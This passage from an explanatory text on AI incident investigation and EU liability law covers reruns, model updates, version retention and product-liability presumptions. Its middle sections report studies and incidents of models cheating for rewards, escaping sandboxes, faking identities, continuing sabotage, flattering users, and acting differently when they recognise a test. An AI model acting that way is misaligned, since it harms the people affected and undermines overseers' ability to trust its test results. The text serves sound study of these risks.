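Ninety-nine clean reruns are better evidence, and suggest that the rate of harmful acts is probably below 3% under the test conditions. They can't show that it is zero, since a model with a 1% rate would still produce 99 clean reruns about 37% of the time. At a 1% rate, an agent that handles 100,000 cases a year would cause harm in about 1,000 of them.

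If the log records a deletion and the accounts are missing, the deletion took place, even if the model doesn't repeat it when the scenario is run again. The reruns also don't rule out a fault by the provider, because a system that deletes records once in a thousand runs may still be badly designed.

A failure to reproduce an act can be evidence that the set-up has changed. Suppose earlier replays from the same point produced the act 45% of the time, but 20 new ones don't produce it at all. If nothing had changed, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 100,000. Something in the set-up is probably different, such as a document, a hidden instruction or the model behind the router, and the investigator should look for it before she concludes anything about the model.

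One deletion in 99 reruns proves that the model can do it in that set-up, but the true rate could be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 5.5%. The second deletion may also have had a different cause from the first. If the provider has replaced the weights since the incident, all of these figures describe the new version.

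## How updates and further learning change behaviour

An update meant to correct decisions about one group of people can reverse a decision about someone else. The two-input loan network gave an applicant with an income of €20,000 and debts of €25,000 a score of −1.5, when the bank requires at least 1. In the unit $h_1 = \max(0,\ a-d)$, debt has a weight of −1. If an update changes that weight to −0.25 and nothing else, the same applicant gets

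$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2-0.25\times 2.5) = 1.375, \qquad \text{score} = 2\times 1.375-1.5 = 1.25,$$

and the bank makes the loan.

The change can affect anyone, because every score uses $h_1$. For debts above €10,000, the bank used to require an income of at least 1.5 times the debt. It now requires at least 0.75 times the debt, so someone who owes €40,000 needs an income of €30,000 instead of €60,000.

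The refused applicant's record could not have changed that weight under the basic training procedure, which adjusts a weight only if a tiny change to it would alter the loss. Because $h_1$ was zero for this applicant, a tiny change to the weight would have left the score at −1.5. Other borrowers' records must have changed the weight, so an investigator asking why the decision changed may have to look at data about people with quite different finances.

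### Side effects and forgetting

Fine-tuning means training a finished network further on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to a particular job. In a language model, the same weights contribute to programming, medical advice and poetry, so training for one can alter the others. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that these changes can happen by accident. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a public set of harmless instructions, and the share of harmful answers in their safety test rose from 5.5% to 31.8%.

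In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same code but the requests explained that it was for a security class.

Anthropic found a similar spillover in 2026. It had trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat for rewards, then tested it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

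A network can also lose abilities during further training. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this in 1989, when they taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it forgot the first. The training loss measures errors only on the examples in use, so further training can overwrite what the network learned from earlier ones. If a bank retrains its scorer on last year's loans alone, and hardly any of those borrowers were self-employed, its estimates for self-employed people may get worse without the training loss showing it. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones.

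### Equally good networks that disagree

Retraining can change decisions even if the data stay the same. Suppose none of the bank's past borrowers owed more than €10,000. Then $h_2 = \max(0,\ d-1)$ is zero for all of them, so its weight in the score doesn't affect the loss, and training leaves that weight at its random starting value. One training run might start it at −1 and another at +3, and both networks would fit the past loans equally well. But an applicant who earns €20,000 and owes €25,000 would score −1.5 on the first and +4.5 on the second.

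Training data don't determine a single network, a problem researchers call underspecification. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google demonstrated it in 2020 with image networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The networks' accuracy was almost equal on the standard test but varied much more on images with altered contrast. The researchers found the same problem in networks that detect eye disease when they tested them on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

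An update can change many of a model's decisions without changing its accuracy. Suppose the old and new versions each get 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right. They agree on every case if they make the same 10 mistakes, disagree on 20 if their mistakes never overlap, and disagree on about 18 if their mistakes are independent ($2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$ of all cases). At a bank with 10,000 applicants, an update that left accuracy at 90% could change the decision for up to 2,000 of them.

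In 2020, Charles Marx and colleagues used American data about reoffending to measure how much similarly accurate models disagree. They found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one could give more than 17% of people a different prediction.

### Four kinds of change

A change in behaviour may come from the weights, the instructions, the provider's servers or what the system has learned since it went into use. An investigator needs different records for each.

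Retraining changes the weights. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, to the point of encouraging users' doubts and anger. The company began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Automated tests and trials with users had gone well. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery, and the company released the update.

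Anthropic made a similar mistake in 2026 when it left the exercises in accepting failure out of Mythos 5's training. It had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. In the released version, it had also adjusted the rewards to discourage unnecessary clarifying questions. Safety tests showed a small decline, but it was no larger than the usual variation between training runs, and Anthropic, like OpenAI, gave more weight to evidence that people liked the model.

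A company can also change a model's behaviour through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each request. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, published antisemitic posts and praised Hitler. xAI blamed instructions that had been active for 16 hours, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. The company said the underlying language model was not the cause. If so, comparing the model's weights from before and after the incident would not have revealed what changed.

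Customers may not notice a provider's update if the product name stays the same. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether 500 numbers were prime. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all the numbers were prime. The March version called almost every number prime and the June version almost none, and neither was reliably checking them. The drop in score therefore reflected a change in the model's usual answer rather than a collapse in ability.

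A server fault can have a similar effect. In August 2025, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to misconfigured servers, which made the answers worse. In the worst hour this affected 16% of requests, but customers still saw the same model name.

### Systems that keep learning

Some systems continue to learn from the cases they handle, so the version that made a decision may no longer exist a few hours later. Their outputs can also influence the data they learn from, which creates a feedback loop.

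Suppose 80% of self-employed applicants would repay, and the bank lends to anyone whose group it expects to repay at least 70% of the time. Two of its first five self-employed borrowers default. The chance of at least two defaults among five such borrowers is about 26%. The bank's system now estimates a repayment rate of 60% and refuses everyone else in the group. Refused applicants have no chance to repay, so no new data can correct the estimate. The bank could collect that data by lending to a few refused applicants chosen at random, although some of those loans would lose money.

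Under Article 15(4) of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use must design them to eliminate feedback loops that could bias later outputs, or to reduce that risk as far as possible. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The article doesn't prohibit learning in use or require providers to save each intermediate version of the system.

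Article 15(4) also leaves open what counts as learning. Some agents save notes during one task and read them during the next. A hospital agent might note that a certain doctor dislikes being woken, and later hesitate to call her, although its weights never changed. The article was probably written with changes to weights in mind, but saved notes can create the same kind of feedback loop.

### Newer models in the same scenario

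Anthropic recreated parts of its 2026 incidents in simulations with eight of its models. In one exercise, it gave models a security task they could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into someone else's system. A second set of exercises, based on ordinary programming and data work, tested whether models would try to get out of a sandbox, a closed-off test area.

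| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in both exercises, but their rate of severely harmful acts was higher than that of Opus 4.6, an older model. Anthropic warns against reading the exact rates as predictions, because another AI system ran the exercises and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%) in the British security test, which had real internet access.

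A model can also do well at one point in a transcript and badly at another. Anthropic gave newer models the records of the real incidents, cut off just before a harmful step, and checked whether they went ahead in their next turn. Opus 5 always held back at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but almost never where the unreleased research model had begun to approach its target's neighbours. Mythos 5.1 held back about 85% of the time in the first case and 75% in the second. Each model was continuing from another model's actions, which may have influenced it.

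Newer models don't always behave better than their predecessors, even on average. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 refused to help with safety research much less often than earlier models, but that Mythos Preview was about twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned software supply chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models.

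OpenAI says its own tests show that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A model can improve overall and still fail more often in one kind of test. If its failure rate falls from 10% to 5% in nine tests and rises from 10% to 30% in a tenth, the average falls to 7.5%. Someone harmed by the tenth kind of failure would learn little from that average. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to it that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

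### Why a better successor doesn't explain the old act

A provider may respond to an investigator by running the new version on the same case and showing that it behaves well. This is useful evidence about the new version, but it explains the old version's action only if the provider knows which difference between the versions caused the change in behaviour.

In the loan network, changing the debt weight in $h_1$ to −0.25 turned the refusal into an approval. Adding a bias of 1.75 to $h_1$ instead would also have raised the score to 1, enough for the loan, as would several other changes. We therefore can't identify one feature of the old network as the reason for the refusal just from the approval that followed the repair.

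Successive language models differ in far more ways. Anthropic suspects, but hasn't confirmed, that models differed in the sandbox exercises mainly because of cheating learned in faulty training tasks, and that removing such tasks helped the newer models.

The new version may also behave better because it recognises the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often in replays but more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement.

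If a model can tell when it is being tested, its test results could greatly understate how often it acts harmfully in real use. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 31% of all test runs, recognises the test in 35% of them, and never acts harmfully when it does. All the harm then comes from the other 65% of runs, where the rate is 31/65, or about 48%. That would be a better estimate for real use than 31%.

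But awareness of being in a simulation can also increase the rate of harmful behaviour. In Anthropic's security exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where their output correctly described their surroundings as simulated. They might have been more careful with real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even in such cases, partly because a model's stated reasons for believing it is in a simulation may be invalid.

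People outside Anthropic can't easily tell how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In Anthropic's audits, a judge connected internal signs of this awareness to a concrete choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that the company doesn't estimate how awareness changed the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, or even in which direction. Awareness doesn't rise with every release. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that a preview of Opus 4.5 was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to mention being tested without being prompted.

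### When an update counts as a substantial modification

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, including credit scoring and recruitment, the provider does this check itself. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification.

Under Article 3(23), a change to a system after sale is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

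The definition also matters for systems that predate the high-risk rules. A significant design change would bring such a system under those rules, and under Recital 177 of the Act, that kind of change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Providers therefore have a reason to describe their updates as minor.

Suppose the triage program has a bug that discards a blood pressure reading whenever a nurse types a comma instead of a decimal point. The engineers correct one line of code and leave the weights alone. Nobody planned for this bug, so whether the fix is a substantial modification depends on whether it "affects" compliance. The more sensible reading is that a fix is not substantial if it restores the behaviour the provider originally assessed. A literal reading would also count improvements, which would require a new assessment for almost every useful repair and give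 providers a reason to put repairs off.

It is harder to say that a fix made by retraining leaves compliance unaffected. If the engineers train the network to rank back pain as more urgent, the changed weights may also alter how it ranks chest pain or headaches. They have to test those rankings too before they can know. If the change follows a serious incident, they may also have to inform the authorities before making it.

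A supplier retrains a bank's credit-scoring model every month on the latest repayments. This is probably not a substantial modification if the supplier planned it in the initial assessment and each new version stays within the plan. Annex IV requires a detailed description of such planned changes and of the technical measures that keep the system compliant. Saying only that the model will be retrained from time to time would hardly be enough. A good plan would name the data and tests, and set limits for accuracy, differences between groups and the number of changed decisions.

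Small changes can add up over successive updates. If each month's version disagrees with the previous one on 3% of applicants, the version after twelve updates could disagree with the original on as many as 36%. The supplier should therefore compare each version with the one it originally assessed as well as with the previous month's.

A company that sells recruitment software built on another firm's language model might replace that model with its successor. The software's purpose and interface stay the same, but every accuracy and bias test in the documentation was run on the old model. Unless the company planned the replacement in detail, this is very likely a substantial modification. The company could argue that new tests show the change doesn't affect compliance, but running those tests would be much of the work of a new assessment.

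If the supplier replaces the model without notice, the software company may unknowingly keep selling a system whose documentation is wrong. Article 25(4), which the Omnibus reworded, requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the software company needs to comply. The new text, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, doesn't mention notice of updates. A careful buyer would insist on such notice and on the right to stay with a fixed version for a time.

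### When a fine-tuner becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk becomes its provider. If a hospital fine-tunes the triage program on its own patients' data, and the change counts as a substantial modification, the hospital takes over the duties on documentation, conformity assessment and incident reporting. A company also becomes a provider if it turns a general chatbot that wasn't high-risk into a tool for ranking job applicants, because the new purpose makes the system high-risk.

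The original company then stops being the provider of that system. Under the amended Article 25(2), it must still cooperate with the new provider, supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. This helps after an incident, when the hospital has to find out whether the fault was there before it fine-tuned the program. The duty doesn't apply if the original company clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. An employer who ignores that condition may take on all the provider's duties without any right to the original company's help.

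The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest a separate test for general-purpose models, under which someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Few companies that fine-tune a large model come close to that threshold. A company below it can still become the provider of a high-risk system built on the model.

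### Keeping the old version

To examine a decision from last year, an investigator needs the version of the system that made it, with its code and settings. For an agent, she also needs the system prompt, the saved notes and the documents it could look up. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend hashing and signing the stored weights and data so that she can show nobody has altered them since.

To learn why the old and new versions differ, she also needs material from the training, including the examples used for the update, the rewards or loss, the random seeds, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. With those, the provider could leave out one part of the update, retrain, and see whether the behaviour returns. She should also ask for results from running both versions on the same cases before the switch. A list of the 300 applicants whose decisions changed would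 be more useful than two accuracy figures.

Limited storage is rarely a good reason to delete old weights. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, so ten years of monthly versions would take up 1.7 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Training data are harder to keep because they may contain personal information that the provider has to delete. The provider could then still have the old weights and test results but be unable to repeat the training.

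If a system learns after every case, saving a full copy each time may be impractical. The provider can instead save a copy each night and keep the day's training examples in order. To recover the version that refused someone at 3 p.m., an engineer loads the previous night's copy and repeats the updates up to that moment. This works only if the provider also recorded any random choices made in training, and rounding may still cause small differences.

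A deployer that rents its model has to rely on the supplier to do all this. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Those weights would be available as evidence, but the promise doesn't give a bank or a hospital the right to run a retired model. Deployers would have to get that right written into the contract before an incident.

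## Who bears the burden when the cause cannot be shown

An investigation can fail because the weights the system used at the time are gone, or it can recover everything and still not explain the system's action. Either way, an injured person still has medical bills, and the AI Act gives her no right to compensation. She can complain to an authority, which can fine the company or restrict sales, but the fine doesn't go to her.

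Compensation for defective products comes from national laws based on an EU directive. The EU has just replaced the 1985 directive with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (a May 2026 correction changed the date from 9 December). Lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Under the new directive it is, and a company that develops an AI system or sells one under its own name counts as its manufacturer.

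The manufacturer can't defend itself by showing that it took care, because this liability doesn't depend on fault. But the claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. None of these three requirements obliges her to show why a network produced its output.

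### Disclosure and presumptions

Under Article 9, a claimant whose evidence makes her claim plausible can have the court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. The manufacturer can ask for her evidence in the same way.

The court can also require the evidence in an easily understandable form. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, notes that a company may have to compile or sort its material instead of handing over existing documents. But the company probably doesn't have to explain its network, because Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which excludes an explanation that nobody has.

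Article 10 lets the claimant replace some of the proof with presumptions, all of which the manufacturer can rebut.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | A defect |
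| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, the causal link or both |

A breach of the AI Act could trigger the second presumption. If the emergency department's triage program were less accurate than the Act requires, that would probably be enough. It is less clear that a breach of the logging duty would be enough, because a log doesn't itself protect the patient.

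The last presumption matters most for neural networks. Recital 48 of the directive gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and says that a claimant need not explain what makes an AI system hard to understand. Opacity alone isn't enough, though, because the claimant must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The directive doesn't define "likely".

### The cyclist's claim

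Suppose the manufacturer sold the car in spring 2027, and in June 2028, when the sun was low, the car failed to brake for the cyclist. The collision broke her leg and wrecked her bicycle. In many countries she would first claim from the driver's insurer, which might then pursue the manufacturer in her place, but in this example she sues the manufacturer herself. She doesn't need to find out whether the camera, the network or the brakes failed, because the manufacturer is also liable for defective components it built into the car.

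With full logs, she may not need any presumption. Suppose they show that she came into view 30 metres ahead, that the car was doing 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), and that the network's estimate never reached the threshold for braking. With a delay of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², the car would have stopped in

$$13.9 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 19 \text{ metres}.$$

A car that braked for her would therefore have missed her, regardless of why the network's estimate stayed low. She still has to show that the failure was a defect, since nobody can expect automatic brakes to work every time. Article 7 helps her because it requires the court to take into account any failure to prevent damage by a product whose very purpose is to prevent it.

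Full logs can also help the manufacturer. If they show her riding out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, even perfect automatic braking would have slowed the car only to about 29 km/h. The manufacturer could argue that she would have suffered some of the injuries anyway, and that her own fault should reduce the award. It couldn't reduce the award by blaming the driver, because Article 13 rules out reductions for the acts of third parties.

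If the manufacturer has the car's logs and withholds them, the court presumes a defect. On a literal reading, this presumption doesn't apply if the car never recorded anything, or if the company deleted the data before it heard of the accident, because the company then has nothing to disclose. On that reading, a company that records nothing is better off than one that records everything and refuses to share it.

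The cyclist would have to use another route. Two witnesses saw her in plain view for several seconds, so she could argue that hitting her without braking was an obvious malfunction. She could also argue that proof is excessively difficult and a defect is likely. Without logs, the manufacturer would have little evidence to rebut either argument. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. A company that keeps logs for only six months may well have deleted them before she sues.

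Finally, suppose the logs are complete and the manufacturer has disclosed the weights, but no expert can explain the low estimate. The manufacturer argues that its system is as safe as anyone can expect, because it misses only 2 cyclists in 1,000. In tests, however, it misses 50 in 1,000 in low sun and 1 in 1,000 otherwise. That weakness could be the defect, but the system's general miss rates don't establish that it caused her collision that evening.

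If low sun only adds misses, 49 of every 50 misses in low sun would not have happened without it, so there is a 98% chance that low sun caused this one. Under Article 10(3), she doesn't even need this calculation. Once she has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused the collision, because hitting a cyclist is typical of a car that overlooks cyclists in low sun. An engineer would need further tests before concluding that a general weakness caused a particular collision.

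The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption by rerunning the same version of the network on the recorded images with the glare removed. If the network still misses her, the glare may not have been the cause. But the manufacturer would then have shown that its car overlooks a clearly visible cyclist, and she could rely on that defect instead.

It could also invoke the development risk defence, which applies if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Driving test cars towards a low sun would have revealed the weakness even if nobody understood it, so being unable to explain the network is not enough for the defence to apply. The defence suits a failure so rare and strange that no feasible test would have found it. Member states can depart from the defence in some circumstances. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude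 it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

### Updates and continued learning

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. The European Union removed this defence for defects in software and updates under the manufacturer's control, and for a lack of updates needed for safety. Being able to supply updates is enough to count as control. If an update in March 2028 made the car's network worse in low sun, or if the manufacturer failed to send out a fix needed for safety, it can't escape liability by showing that the car was fine when it left the factory.

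The court must consider how a system's ability to learn in use affects its safety. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so arguing that the network learned the behaviour by itself is a poor defence.

Under Article 7(3), the old version can't be considered defective solely because a later version brakes correctly on the same images. The cyclist could still use the later version as evidence that a safer network was possible.

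Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. They can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part the modification didn't affect. Someone who rebuilt a car's engine can prove this easily enough if the claim is about its seat belts, but it is much harder for a company that fine-tuned a network, because fine-tuning can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to change.

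### How far the member states have got

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps, and five with no known progress, including Spain and Greece. Germany passed its law on 8 October. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

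In a country that misses the deadline, the cyclist can't normally rely on the directive itself against a private company. The court would apply existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. She might also be able to claim damages from the state for its delay.

National laws may also differ. Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding versions of the "excessive difficulties" test, and Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this. In its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Wolf Theiss expects court decisions under the new rules to take some time, since the rules cover only new products. Cars already on the road will stay under the old law.

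### Losses that the directive leaves out

The directive compensates people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work.

A wrongly refused loan is not on the list. If a bank's program turns down an applicant who then pays €4,000 more in interest elsewhere, the applicant has no claim under the directive, even if the mistake is clear. Recital 24 confirms that neither purely financial loss nor discrimination is enough by itself. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, and adds that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses from its agent. A family may have a claim under the directive if an agent deletes its photographs, but a company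 has none if an agent deletes its customer accounts.

Other laws fill part of this gap. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation if a breach of its rules harms them. Under EU equality law, a job applicant who shows facts that suggest discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the employer. But if the bank's mistake broke neither law, the person it harmed generally has to prove fault or breach of contract under national rules.

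### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, that could have helped with such claims. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the system's output, the court could have presumed that influence, which often nobody can prove when the network is opaque. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the loss.

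The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The attacks by AI agents in 2026 reopened the argument. In an October debate in the European Parliament, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and wanted the rules to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Her reply is reasonable on preventing harm, but the Act doesn't compensate people who are harmed.

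Van Sparrentak identifies a real gap around testing. A manufacturer is not liable under the Product Liability Directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. This exemption would probably protect the developer of an unreleased model that escapes from a test. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute warns that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies run harmful experiments.

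### Should the manufacturer carry the uncertainty?

The main argument for easing the claimant's burden is that manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people those products injure, according to Mondaq's *Defective by design*. The cyclist didn't choose the network, train it or decide what the car would record.

The burden of proof also affects whether companies keep records. Suppose a car maker faces 50 claims a year of €200,000 each, and full logs would clear the car in 20 of them and show a defect in the other 30. If courts presume a defect whenever logs are missing, the company pays 50 claims without logs and 30 with them, so logging saves it €4 million. If claimants lose whenever logs are missing, the company pays nothing without logs and 30 claims with them, so logging costs it €6 million. The directive falls somewhere between these two rules, because it penalises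 a company for withholding evidence but not clearly for failing to create it.

Europe has held manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault since the 1980s, so the stronger objection to the presumptions is that they could also remove the need for a defect. A manufacturer that can't explain its network may find it as hard to disprove a defect as the cyclist finds it to prove one. It would then have to compensate everyone its cars hit, whether or not the cars were defective.

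Requiring that a defect be likely limits this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose ten claimants each have a 60% chance of being right about the defect. If the court presumes a defect in all ten cases and the company can't rebut it, the company will pay for about four defects that didn't exist. If the court demands full proof, about six people with good claims will get nothing. The presumption leads to fewer wrong rulings, and a company can spread their cost over all its customers, which an injured cyclist can't do. At 30%, the presumption would lead to more wrong rulings than demanding full proof, so a great deal depends on how courts interpret "likely".

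The other objection is that liability may discourage useful systems. Automatic brakes that prevent 1,000 injuries and fail to prevent 50 are well worth having, but the manufacturer may have to pay for the 50 and earns nothing directly from the 1,000. At €200,000 each, 50 claims would add €100 to the cost of each of 100,000 cars. That probably wouldn't keep the brakes off the market, but one large claim could bankrupt a small company with few customers. In a statement to the Bundestag (2026), Germany's chambers of commerce also called for procedural fairness in the disclosure rules.

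Under the directive, the car maker can agree by contract not to recover the compensation from a small software company that supplies a defective network. The cyclist can still sue either company.
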